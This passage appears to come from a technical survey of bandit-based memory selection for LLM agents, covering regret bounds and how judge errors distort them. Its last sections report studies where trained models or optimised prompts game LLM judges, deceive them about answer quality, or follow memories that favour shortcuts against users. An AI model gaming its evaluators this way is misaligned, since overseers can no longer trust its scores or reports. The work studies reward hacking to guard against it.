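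Using operations as arms keeps the set small and, in MemCon and LIMBO, fixed. But the value of an operation such as "retrieve three entries" depends on what the bank contains, so it changes as the bank fills. Jiang and colleagues state the UCB1 bound for an idealised controller whose operations have fixed reward distributions, and they explain that it does not guarantee the real controller's regret. In the real system, the bank changes, several decisions share one reward, and that reward arrives only when the task ends. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) describes a similar controller that can gradually discount old rewards. Discounting helps the estimates keep up with a changing bank, but the logarithmic proof relies on averages that keep getting more precise, and discounted averages do not.

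### When the bank keeps changing

After each task, a language model in U-Mem compares the new memories with the ones it retrieved, and can add a new memory, merge it with an old one, or remove a duplicate. Merging and deletion appear to help, since accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 52.4% to 49.2% when Wu and colleagues turned them off. But adding, merging, or removing a memory changes the set of arms. A merged memory has new text and no record of its own, so U-Mem bases a new memory's starting utility estimate on the ten most similar memories, which works well only if similar texts have similar utility.

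Research on bandits with growing sets of arms usually measures regret against the best arm available at the time. UCB1's counting argument then still works for each memory separately. If the agent has created M memories by task T, its regret is at most of the order of M × ln T, provided the gaps don't shrink towards zero. Capping the total number of memories ever created keeps the bound logarithmic. If M grows like ln T, the bound grows like (ln T)². If the agent creates memories at a steady rate, M is proportional to T and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

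Better analysis alone would not solve this last case. Under Lai and Robbins's asymptotic formula, a consistent algorithm needs about 451 uses over 10,000 tasks to establish that a memory like B is worse than A. An agent that adds one such memory every ten tasks would end with 1,000 of them and need about 451,000 uses to test them all. The agent therefore has to judge most memories on much less evidence, or infer their value from other memories.

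Regret measured against the best memory currently in the bank also leaves out the loss from deleting a better one. If the agent deletes A and keeps B, its regret by this measure is zero from then on, although its success rate is 10 percentage points lower than with A. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing CASCADE with the best possible solution to each task, so a missing memory counts as a loss.

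A deletion can also help long after the agent makes it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a stream of 400 tasks. Over the first 100, MemCon's success rate was one percentage point lower with merging and deletion than without them. Over the last 100, it was eight points higher, 64% compared with 56%. MemCon's bandit rule credits a deletion only with the result of the current task, so it leaves out most of this benefit.

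### When several memories share one reward

Suppose an agent always retrieves memories A and B together. Both receive the same rewards, so if their estimates start equal, they stay equal, and the agent can't learn the difference in their value however many tasks it completes. The same problem affects, less severely, any agent whose prompt contains several memories.

In a combinatorial bandit problem, the algorithm chooses a set of arms in each round. UCB-type algorithms can still achieve logarithmic regret if they observe a separate reward for each chosen arm and the total reward is the sum of these. For example, a website that shows five advertisements can see which ones people click. An agent with several memories in its prompt gets only one result for the whole prompt. It could treat every possible set of memories as an arm, and UCB1's theorem would then apply. But there are 161,700 ways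 to choose three memories from 100, so the logarithmic bound would be too large to be useful on any realistic run.

A memory's contribution to the chance of success may depend on what else the agent has retrieved. When U-Mem took one memory from each store, accuracy on HotpotQA was 50.2%. It rose to 52.4% with three from each and fell to 48.8% with ten. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to distracting material in the prompt. These results suggest that memories don't each add a fixed amount to the chance of success, an assumption that would reduce the problem to 100 unknown numbers.

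Dividing the credit more finely has not solved the problem so far. Xu and colleagues tried to split each reward between an agent's components, partly with Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over the combinations it could be part of. This performed worse than giving every component the full reward, apparently because the individual contributions were too noisy to estimate. Zhang and colleagues list the same ambiguity in assigning credit among MemRL's limitations.

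CASCADE's main version avoids shared credit by retrieving one past solution per task. Guo and colleagues also tested a version that retrieves several, and success generally improved as it retrieved more. Their stated regret bound is for the version that retrieves one.

### When the best memory depends on the task

Regret is measured against always using the best single memory, which can be a low standard. Suppose half the tasks are database queries and half are spreadsheets. Memory A succeeds on 80% of the queries and 40% of the spreadsheets, while memory B succeeds on 30% and 70%, so they average 60% and 50%. An agent that always uses A has zero regret and succeeds on 6,000 of 10,000 tasks. An agent that uses A for queries and B for spreadsheets would succeed on 7,500.

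A contextual bandit algorithm receives a description of each task before it chooses an arm. The simplest version runs a separate bandit for each type of task. Each bandit has logarithmic regret under the usual assumptions, so the total is also logarithmic, multiplied by the number of types. MemCon similarly keeps separate estimates for each combination of features such as the type of goal, the agent's progress and the size of the memory bank.

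Types can be too coarse or too fine. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of 134 simulated household tasks, MemCon encountered 312 distinct combinations and succeeded on 67.9% of tasks. With a coarser description, which produced 68 combinations, success was lower, at 63.4%, presumably because the description grouped together situations that called for different operations. With a much finer one, which produced 3,420 combinations, success was 61.2%, and the estimates had not converged by the end of the run.

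The alternative is to share information across tasks through a model that predicts the reward from each task's features. LIMBO uses a linear model with 12 features, including the length of the prompt and whether the previous task succeeded. The standard regret guarantee for linear contextual bandits grows roughly like √T, which is faster than logarithmic growth, because two options may be almost equally good for some tasks and so there may be no minimum gap. At a million tasks, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14. Sharma and colleagues state no regret bound for LIMBO.

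Guo and colleagues prove a bound for CASCADE and describe the result as "no-regret" learning, which means that average regret per task tends to zero. This is a weaker property than logarithmic regret. They divide the regret into a coverage gap and a retrieval regret. The coverage gap is the loss that remains when the agent uses the best solution in its bank, since even that solution may not fit the task. The retrieval regret is the additional loss from choosing a worse stored solution.

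The retrieval regret grows at most like √T, up to logarithmic factors. For d > 1, the coverage gap grows at most like T^((d−1)/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension of the tasks, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. This bound is also √T when d = 2, but it rises to T^0.9 when d = 10. Halving the bound on the average loss per task then takes about 1,000 times as many tasks.

The bound on the coverage gap requires that similar tasks have similar solutions, that similar tasks recur often enough, and that the model always has some chance of success. The bound on retrieval regret requires a sufficiently wide neural network and the usual assumptions for bandits of this kind. CASCADE's initial search must also be reliable, because retrieval regret compares the algorithm's choice with the best solution anywhere in the bank, while the algorithm chooses only from the search's shortlist.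 If the search regularly leaves out a much better solution, this regret grows in proportion to T.

These assumptions are plausible for a help desk that keeps receiving variations on the same few hundred requests, but much less plausible for an agent whose work is always new. The proof also relies on the reward reflecting true success or failure. CASCADE stores whatever passes, so with a lenient judge the bank would collect wrong solutions as well as right ones.

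Learning which solution to retrieve had a moderate measured benefit. CASCADE averaged a 66.7% success rate across 12 tasks, including medical diagnosis and writing database queries. A version that stored solutions the same way but did not learn how to choose between them averaged 63.8%.

### When each memory gets only a few uses

Even if memories were ideal arms, most of these experiments would be too short. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, UCB1's bound rules out nothing on runs of fewer than about 7,100 tasks. Sharma and colleagues ran LIMBO on streams of 500, where the worst possible loss is 500 × 0.1 = 50 successes. The leading term of the bound is

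8 × ln 500 / 0.1 ≈ 497.

For the leading term to fall below the worst possible loss at this length, the gap would have to exceed about 32 percentage points.

The lower bound is no more informative here. Its asymptotic formula gives about 305 uses of B, more than the 250 expected from random choice, so 500 tasks are too few for the formula to apply.

The longest streams for U-Mem and CASCADE, at 2,000 and 5,000 tasks, are also shorter than 7,100, and real memory banks hold far more than two memories.

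The number of uses per memory is smaller still. On HotpotQA, U-Mem makes at most six retrievals on each of 2,000 training tasks, or 12,000 in all. If each task left one new memory in the bank, the average memory would be used at most six times. With U-Mem's settings, the standard deviation of that memory's estimated utility would then be at least 0.25, or two and a half times the gap between A and B. Even if both estimates were exactly right, B would have the higher draw at least 39% of the time.

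An agent can still learn something useful in 500 tasks. On a set of operating-system tasks, LIMBO used no past examples on 17% of the first 50 tasks and on about 4% of the rest, as it learned that examples helped. Large differences also show up much sooner than small ones. If a harmful memory cut the success rate from 60% to 10%, the Lai and Robbins formula would give only about 11 uses of it over 500 tasks, and UCB1's leading term would be about 99 lost successes out of a possible 250. A short run can therefore be enough to identify a harmful memory, even when it is far too short to separate A from B.

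## What happens to regret when the judge makes fixed errors

Suppose an agent has only memories A and B, keeps both for the whole run and uses one of them on each task. The memories then behave like the arms in the logarithmic regret theorems, except that the algorithm receives a judge's verdict instead of the true result. The judge passes some wrong work and fails some right work, but its error rates for each memory never change.

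Judge regret stays logarithmic under these conditions, however inaccurate the judge is. True regret stays logarithmic only if the judge still scores the best memory highest, and the algorithm cannot check this from the scores.

### The expected judge score

A pass can come from right work that the judge recognises or from wrong work whose error it misses. If memory a has true utility u(a), its expected judge score is therefore

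s(a) = sensitivity × u(a) + leniency × (1 − u(a)).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for judges that score models on benchmarks. Their worked example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a leniency of 0.3. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a leniency of 0.31, memory A scores 0.54 from right work plus 0.124 from wrong work, or 0.664. Memory B scores 0.45 plus 0.155, or 0.605.

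A's inflation is therefore 0.064 and B's is 0.105. The judge has the same error rates for both memories, but B's score rises more because B produces more wrong work for the judge to pass. Inflation falls as the success rate rises, and with these error rates it turns negative above about 76%, because the judge then wrongly fails more work than it wrongly passes.

The formula can also be written as

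s(a) = leniency + J × u(a), where J = sensitivity − leniency.

J, called Youden's index, is a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Here it is 0.59. If the judge has the same error rates for both memories, the gap between their scores is J times the true gap, so A's lead of 0.1 shrinks to 0.059.

### From judge regret to true regret

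If the tasks are independent draws from an unchanging mix, each use of A gets a pass with probability 0.664 and each use of B with probability 0.605. This is an ordinary bandit problem in which the two arms have different success rates, so the upper bounds for UCB1, KL-UCB and Thompson sampling apply to judge regret.

Low judge regret is not evidence of a good judge, because the proofs do not assume any relation between a pass and correct work. If a judge passed only wrong work, judge regret would still be logarithmic, and the algorithm would settle on the memory that produced wrong work most often. If a judge passed everything, every algorithm would have zero judge regret.

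The theorems limit the uses of every memory except the one with the top score. If the top memory is also the best one, the UCB1 theorem gives

True regret ≤ Σ Δ(a) × [8 ln T / (s(best) − s(a))² + 1 + π²/3], summed over the worse memories.

The gaps in true utility and in judge scores are both constants, so the bound is logarithmic.

If another memory has the top score, the theorem instead limits how often the algorithm uses the best memory, so true regret grows in proportion to T. If the best memory ties with a worse one for the top score, there is no logarithmic guarantee either, because the scores don't distinguish between them.

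Since a memory's score is its true utility plus its inflation, the best memory comes first exactly when, for every rival a,

inflation(a) − inflation(best) < Δ(a).

The condition requires each rival's extra inflation to be smaller than its gap. Inflation that all memories share does not affect this condition. In the example, B's extra inflation is 0.041 and its gap is 0.1, so A stays ahead.

When the condition fails, the damage still has a limit. Each use of memory a costs its gap in judge scores, measured from the best memory, plus its extra inflation. Judge regret already covers the first part, because it measures from the top score. Summing over all tasks gives

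True regret ≤ judge regret + T × (largest extra inflation of any rival, or zero if none has any).

For example, if no memory's inflation exceeded the best memory's by more than 0.01, the judge's errors could add at most 100 lost successes to the judge regret over 10,000 tasks, even if the judge ranked the memories wrongly. But this extra loss would recur every 10,000 tasks.

### Three judges over 10,000 tasks

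Putting judge scores into Lai and Robbins's asymptotic formula shows roughly what each kind of judge would cost an efficient algorithm.

With an honest reward, the result is the earlier one of 451 uses of B and about 45 lost successes.

With a leniency of 0.31 for both memories, the scores are 0.664 and 0.605. The divergence kl(0.605, 0.664) is 0.0076, compared with 0.0204 for the honest reward, so each use of B provides just over a third as much evidence. The formula gives 1,211 uses of B and about 121 lost successes. Evidence per use is roughly proportional to the square of the score gap, so halving the judge's J would require about four times as many uses. The bound in UCB1's theorem also weakens, and now gives no useful limit on regret for runs shorter than about 23,000 tasks, up from 7,100.

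Now suppose the judge passes 54% of the wrong work done with B but still only 31% of the wrong work done with A. B's score becomes 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72, which is higher than A's. The algorithm therefore uses A for only about 1,229 tasks and B for the other 8,771, which produces about 880 fewer successes than using A every time.

| Judge | Score of A | Score of B | Judge regret | True regret | True regret over 1,000,000 tasks |
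|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reward | 0.600 | 0.500 | 45 | 45 | 68 |
| Leniency 0.31 for both | 0.664 | 0.605 | 71 | 121 | 182 |
| Leniency 0.31 for A, 0.54 for B | 0.664 | 0.720 | 69 | 877 | about 99,800 |

The last two judges produce almost the same judge regret. A developer who plotted it over time would see two similar curves flatten out, although one agent was losing seven times as many successes as the other.

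When the judge ranks the arms in the wrong order, a more efficient algorithm also does worse. In an idealised run with the last judge, UCB1 uses arm A about 1,730 times because its exploration bonus is larger. It loses about 827 successes, 50 fewer than an algorithm that matches the formula.

### What it takes to reverse the order

B overtakes A once the judge's leniency for B passes about 0.43. In general, if the judge has the same sensitivity for both memories, the extra leniency that B needs is

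J × Δ / (1 − u(B)),

where J is the judge's value for A. In the example this is 0.059/0.5, or about 0.12. Leniency only affects wrong work, so it matters more on hard tasks. If A succeeded on 20% of tasks and B on 10%, an extra leniency of 0.07 for B would reverse the order. If they succeeded on 95% and 85%, it would take 0.39.

B can also score higher than A, the better memory, if the judge is too harsh on A's work. With a leniency of 0.31 for both memories, this happens when the judge's sensitivity for A's work falls from 0.9 to below about 0.80. Sensitivity might fall that far if A led to short, correct answers that the judge mistook for incomplete ones.

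If the error rate is the same for every memory, it can't reverse the order as long as J is positive, but it can make the order impossible to learn in practice. With a leniency of 0.8 for both, the scores are 0.86 and 0.85. The formula then gives about 22,600 uses of B, more than twice the number of tasks.

A judge's leniency towards a memory is an average over the kinds of mistake the memory leads to. If most of A's failures are programs that crash and most of B's are programs that run but return a slightly wrong total, a judge that reads the code will probably miss more of B's failures.

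Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's errors can depend on which model's answers it judges. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and larger models judged the answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers, so low that its verdicts on them may have carried no information about correctness, and 0.38 for Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Both judges did better on maths questions, where the differences between Gemma 3 and Qwen were small enough to be due to chance.

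These differences are between models, and two memories used by the same model would probably produce more similar work. But a much smaller difference than Fiedler found is enough in the example, where B overtakes A when J is 0.59 for A's work and 0.47 for B's.

A larger memory bank makes a reversal more likely, because the condition has to hold for every other memory. With 100 memories, a single one whose failures are hard for the judge to spot is enough to make true regret linear. Mistakes in ranking the memories below the top one don't matter in the long run, because the algorithm rarely uses any of them.

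### Why judge scores alone cannot settle the matter

An algorithm that sees B score 0.72 and A score 0.664 might try to work out whether B is really better. No amount of data can tell it. Consider two possible worlds, with a sensitivity of 0.9 in both:

| | B is overrated | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of A | 60% | 60% |
| True utility of B | 50% | 69.5% |
| Leniency for A | 0.31 | 0.31 |
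| Leniency for B | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Score of A | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Score of B | 0.720 | 0.720 |

Each verdict has the same probability of being a pass in both worlds. An algorithm's choices depend only on past verdicts and its own random draws, so on average it uses B equally often in both. Call this number n. Its expected true regret is

- 0.1 × n if B is overrated, and
- 0.095 × (T − n) if B is better.

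If regret in the first world grows more slowly than T, then n/T tends to zero. The algorithm then uses A on nearly every task, so its regret in the second world grows like 0.095 × T. Likewise, if regret in the second world grows more slowly than T, regret in the first grows linearly. No algorithm can have sublinear true regret in both worlds, whatever its exploration bonus or starting assumptions.

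In Lai and Robbins's proof, the real problem and its alternative have slightly different reward distributions, so the agent can tell them apart by using B enough times. Here the distributions are identical, so the divergence between them is zero and the agent can't tell the two problems apart however many times it uses B.

For 10,000 tasks, the smallest loss an algorithm can guarantee in both worlds is about 487 successes. It achieves this by using B on about 49% of tasks. Choosing by coin toss on each task guarantees a loss of at most 500, so without more knowledge of the judge's errors, the verdicts barely improve the guarantee.

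One way to add that knowledge is to measure the judge's error rates on a sample of work with human labels. Lee and colleagues then correct the score by solving the formula for true utility:

u(a) = (s(a) − leniency) / (sensitivity − leniency).

With the judge's true error rates, the correction turns A's 0.664 back into 0.6. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid even if the labelled sample and the work being scored have different shares of right answers, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the work is right. Under that condition, the error rates can be measured once and reused for other work.

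That shortcut gives the wrong answer in the world where B is overrated. If the developer labels only work done with A, the estimated leniency is 0.31, and the corrected figure for B is 0.41/0.59, or 69.5%. The correction makes the overrated B look the same as the B that really is better in the other world. It also widens B's false lead from 0.056 to 0.095, because it divides the difference in scores by J.

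Fiedler found an error of this kind in the MMLU-Pro answers. One model was more accurate, but a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked it lower, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. In Fiedler's simulations, when the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected.

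A shared correction can't help a bandit algorithm choose, even when the error rates are the same. It subtracts one number from every score and divides by another, so their order doesn't change. The gap between scores grows, but the noise grows by the same factor, so the efficient algorithm still needs about 1,211 uses of B. The correction is useful for reporting a success rate, which is what Lee and colleagues designed it for.

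Telling the two worlds apart requires true results for work done with B itself, and collecting these for every memory is expensive. In one case that Lee and colleagues calculate, with a leniency of 0.3, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a system that the judge passes 30% of the time, a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 labels. At that rate, a bank of 100 memories would need 20,000. Verifying only some uses, and letting the algorithm decide which ones, is cheaper.

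### Comparing runs with and without a memory

Another way to make scores more reliable is to compare runs with and without the memory, as U-Mem does. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, give the clearest account of why this helps. Their system stores facts about a user, such as a home city, that may have gone out of date without anyone saying so. For each query it decides whether to give the agent the stored fact or withhold it. The evidence for that decision is

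d = (result with the memory) − (result without it),

for the same query. A positive d favours using the fact, and a negative d favours withholding it.

Subtracting the agent's result without the memory removes the effect of task difficulty, which matters when an agent uses different memories on different tasks. Suppose the agent alone succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Memory A adds 10 percentage points to both figures and memory B adds 5, but the agent retrieves A only for hard tasks and B only for easy ones. The raw success rates are then 30% with A and 85% with B. Subtracting the agent's success rate without memory leaves 10 points for A and 5 for B, which correctly ranks A above B.

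The subtraction also removes any bias that the judge applies equally to both answers. For example, if a judge that scores on a scale marks everything about law two points too high, the extra points cancel. For a pass-or-fail judge with the same error rates with and without the memory, the leniency term cancels and the expected difference is J times the true gain, so the judge still understates every gain.

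Bias that comes from the memory itself does not cancel:

expected difference in score = true gain + inflation with the memory − inflation without it.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 40% of tasks without a memory, and the judge's leniency for that work is 0.31. The score without a memory is then 0.546. Memory A raises the score by 0.118, and its true gain is 0.2. Memory B, with a leniency of 0.54, raises the score by 0.174, so it still looks better even though its true gain is only 0.1. When the agent uses both memories on the same mix of tasks, subtracting 0.546 from both scores can't change their order, so comparing them with the no-memory score doesn't restore the ranking condition.

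Kang and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by scoring answers on whether they match the known correct answer. Their guarantee for tracking each fact separately assumes that every comparison has the right sign, so that d favours using the memory whenever using it is truly better. This assumption is stricter than the ranking condition, which only has to hold on average. A memory that made wrong answers more convincing to an LLM judge would violate the stricter assumption.

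Kang and colleagues did test random errors. RegimeCouncil chooses between two simpler rules, one that uses only the latest result for the fact in question and one that pools recent results for all facts. On queries where the two rules disagree, RegimeCouncil was more accurate than the better rule by a median of 7.3 percentage points. This advantage fell to 3.5 points when Kang and colleagues flipped 5% of the feedback at random, and to 1.0 when they flipped 10%. Random flips lower J without favouring any memory, so they are milder than the errors that reverse a ranking. The system is probably sensitive to them because one of its rules relies on a single result.

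To avoid running every task twice, Kang and colleagues also describe a version that needs only one answer per query. On a random 5% of queries, it does the opposite of what it would otherwise choose. It then weights each result by the inverse of the probability of the choice that produced it. If the system had a 95% chance of using the memory, a success with it counts as 1/0.95, or about +1.05, and a success without it counts as −1/0.05, or −20. These values average out to the true difference, but each one is very noisy. Average accuracy over all queries was 68.9%, compared with 71.6% when the system saw both results. If the results came from a judge, the weighted values would average out to the difference in judge scores, including any bias from the memory.

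### What judge-swap tests measure

Some developers of bandit systems check their results with a different judge. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) does this for a system that sends each prompt to one of three language models. The models are the arms, and the reward is DeepSeek-R1's score for reasoning, instruction following and clarity. Taberner-Miller had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the same answers to 2,000 prompts, then reran the bandit with each judge's scores.

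Over 1,328 test prompts, regret was 51.0 with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, 32.8 with GPT-4.1-mini and 37.6 with Claude. Choosing models at random gave 106.2, 71.9 and 97.6, so the algorithm cut regret by more than half with every judge. These figures are judge regret, the gap between the algorithm's rewards and the best possible rewards from the same judge. An algorithm can reduce that gap whether or not the judge is right. Taberner-Miller leaves a comparison with human preferences to future work.

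The test provides some indirect evidence about the ranking condition. All three judges ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, Mistral Large second and Llama 3.1 8B third. Llama trails by at least 0.09 with every judge, so its last place is probably real. Gemini's lead over Mistral is only about 0.012 with each judge, and a shared preference of that size for Gemini's style would be enough to produce it.

The closest to a test of true regret is a cross-check in which one judge picks the best model for each prompt and another scores the picks. The picks earned between 95.8% and 97.5% of the highest reward possible under the second judge, a loss Taberner-Miller describes as small in practice. The loss is small as a share of total reward but large compared with the regret the algorithm is trying to reduce. When GPT-4.1-mini picked and DeepSeek-R1 scored, the loss was 0.040 per prompt. The algorithm's regret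 with DeepSeek-R1 as judge was 51.0 over 1,328 prompts, or 0.038 per prompt. A loss from following the wrong judge also recurs on every prompt, however long the run.

In all six pairings, the picks also scored lower on average than using Gemini for every prompt. With DeepSeek-R1 scoring, for example, GPT-4.1-mini's picks averaged 0.926 and Gemini alone averaged 0.935. The judges therefore agree on which model is best overall but much less on which is best for a given prompt. Part of the disagreement is random error in single scores, which a bandit algorithm would average out over many prompts. The prompts come from benchmarks with answer keys or program tests, so measuring regret directly in correct answers looks feasible.

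*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) presents QueryBandits, which chooses among five ways of rewriting a question before GPT-4o answers it. The reward gives 60% of the weight to an LLM judge's verdict and 40% to two measures of how closely the answer's wording matches a reference. Regret is the best reward any rewrite could have earned on the question minus the reward received, so it too is calculated from the system's own scores.

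In QueryBandits, Cho and colleagues compared the verdicts of several OpenAI models on 1,000 questions and found that pairs of models agreed on 81% to 96% of them. They report no bandit run with a different judge, so the judge swap didn't measure regret. Agreement between related models is also weak evidence of accuracy, because two judges that miss the same mistakes agree just as often when B is overrated as when B is better.

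Cho and colleagues compared the reward with human labels, which is stronger evidence. A randomly chosen correct answer has a higher reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 97% of the time. This rules out a reward with little connection to correctness. But the figure pools all the answers, while the ranking condition concerns the average inflation of each rewrite. Four of the five rewrites have reported average accuracies within 2.4 percentage points of one another, so a small difference in inflation could change their order. The wording measures could produce such a difference, since a rewrite that led to correct but differently phrased answers would receive a lower reward. Checking for this would require human labels for each rewrite separately.

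## What happens when a memory can raise its own score

The logarithmic bounds assume that arms cannot alter their rewards. A stored memory can break this assumption by making the agent's wrong answers more convincing to the judge.

The added regret depends on the total inflation over the run. UCB and Thompson sampling still work well if that total is bounded. But if a memory inflates its score a little every time the agent uses it, the total has no fixed limit. Once the inflation per use exceeds the gap between that memory's true mean reward and the best memory's, true regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

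### How a memory's text affects its score

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfSuite, a system in which a stored lesson could raise its own score. Judges that run on the agent's own base model pass or fail each attempt, and the verdict counts for or against every lesson the agent retrieved for the task. Lessons with poor records become candidates for deletion, but a lesson that made failed attempts look successful would build up a good record. The judges' prompts can also include the lessons, so a lesson might influence a judge directly as well as through the agent's work.

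SelfSuite has some protection against this because its judges also see the records the agent's actions left behind, such as the final contents of a database.

Agents rely on the memories they retrieve. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examined the working notes of web agents and found an average of 8 to 12 explicit mentions of memories per task. Gemini agents referred to at least one memory in over 95% of tasks, and GPT agents in over 75%.

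A memory's score can diverge from its true utility in three ways. The agent may keep memories that the judge happens to overrate, it may write memories that teach it to please the judge, or a memory may improve the style of the agent's work but not the substance.

### Selecting memories that the judge overrates

Suppose the judge accurately scores memory A at 0.60, and the bank also holds 100 memories like B, each with a true success rate of 0.50. The judge's inflation of these 100 scores averages zero but varies between memories with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most overrated of the 100 would be inflated by about 0.125 on average, giving it a score of 0.625, above A's. With only 10 such memories, the highest inflation would average about 0.077, and A would usually stay ahead.

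Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of selecting computer programs by a judge's score. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them without seeing a reference solution or any test results. Zhou ran hidden tests on every program to find the true pass rate. For a random program, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. For the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the difference was 59 points, although the true pass rate had risen only from 27% to 29%. When Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, was the judge, the difference after selection was still 38 points.

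Selecting the best of 16 programs is a harsher test than a bandit algorithm would face because it relies on one verdict per program. The judge's random errors therefore affect the selection along with its consistent ones, whereas a bandit algorithm averages out most of the random errors.

Selection can also go wrong when the agent first stores a memory. ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents, saves a few short lessons from every task and labels them as successes or failures according to an LLM judge. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* checked these labels on online shopping tasks. When the agent used Gemini, 52.9% of the lessons labelled as successes came from failed runs, and when it used GPT, 59.5% did. ReasoningBank words all these lessons as positive guidance, so the agent can't tell from the text that the original attempt failed.

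### Writing memories that please the judge

An agent that writes its own memories can also produce new ones that the judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from a contract-review system. One model flagged problem clauses and explained its decisions, and an LLM judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. Another model repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to raise the judge's score. It eventually added set wording that the judge favoured, and the first model then used that wording in every explanation. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the first model's precision at finding problem clauses did not change.

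Instructions of this kind work much like a memory, since they stay in the prompt for later tasks while the model's weights remain fixed. According to Wahi, nothing in the earlier revisions indicated that the judge preferred certain words. The search found this preference because matching the wording was an easier way to score well than finding clauses more precisely.

This is a single incident from a field report, not a controlled experiment. Wahi's test sets had 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from one run. But re-running an unchanged test set usually moved the result by at most one case, so such a large rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

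In a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi explains why stored text can spread the problem. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt or memory can affect a whole class of later answers, while a misleading explanation in one conversation may affect only one. A developer can read and remove stored text, which is much harder with a habit trained into a model's weights. But reading a memory may not reveal its effect, because a short instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

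Agents also seem to follow such memories. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) built 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and their feedback, then a new request. The record favoured a shortcut that had earned good feedback but was now against the interests of the user or the business. For example, an agent whose refunds had pleased earlier customers might offer a refund to someone who had not asked for one. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases.

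Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, so their result shows how readily agents follow such memories, but not how often agents would write them. A bandit algorithm would reinforce the shortcut, since each use would add more good feedback to the memory that recommended it.

### Improving the style but not the answer

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to a memory that raises its own score, in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a separate model to write a piece of text to place before each question, so as to maximise the score that an LLM judge gave the answer. They did not change the model that answered the questions. On MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, the average score of Command R7B, a small model, rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10.

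The added text did not improve the answers. Alazraki and colleagues checked the final answers to the maths and reasoning questions, and accuracy across the three models they tested was 45.9% without the added text and 44.2% with it. Human experts also rated all of Command R7B's answers without knowing which had used the added text, and the average ratings were 6.22 without it and 6.24 with it. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judge was responding to a clearer layout.

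The judge's score rose by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is too little to close the gap between A and B, but it would reverse the order of two memories whose true success rates were five percentage points apart. The rise was smaller for the two larger models, at about 0.04 and 0.02.

Three judges that were not used in training also gave Command R7B's answers higher scores with the added text.

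Most of the texts were written for a single question, whereas an agent reuses a memory across tasks. When the model writing the texts could not see the question, the score still reached 7.76. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

### Whether a stronger judge removes the problem

Zhou also trained Qwen3-4B against its own verdicts. The model answered school maths questions, judged its answers without a reference solution, and learned to produce more of the kind it had passed. After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 72% to 94%, while the true success rate stayed near 20%. As a control, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's scores did not inflate, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts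 rather than from the training method.

Other judges made many of the same mistakes. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three model families, and 55% of the answers passed all three.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length before it answered. This matters because a judge can overrate only work that is wrong, so inflation cannot exceed the failure rate. In a test where the model did reason step by step and started at 84% correct, the judge's pass rate after training was only about 9 percentage points too high. For the same reason, B's inflation can never exceed 0.5, and the score of a memory that succeeds on 95% of tasks can never be inflated by more than 0.05.

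On the maths questions, making the judge write down its own answer before comparing answers cut its leniency to 1%, while telling it to recompute the answer left its leniency at 72%. The method needs a judge that can solve the task and answers that it can match exactly. On the programming problems, the method made the smallest judge slightly worse because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. It does not yet extend to open-ended work such as summaries, for which developers rely on LLM judges most.

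In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to earn high scores from small judges on open-ended tasks. They used the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. Most models trained against the small judges that gave a score immediately reached the top score of 9, but their scores from the larger model eventually fell. Liu and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 with reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences.

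Judges that reasoned before scoring could still be deceived. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the trained models and found that it consistently avoided the task and misled the judge about the quality of its response. The deception also worked on the larger model, whose rising scores had made the problem appear solved, and on GPT-4.1 in a separate benchmark.

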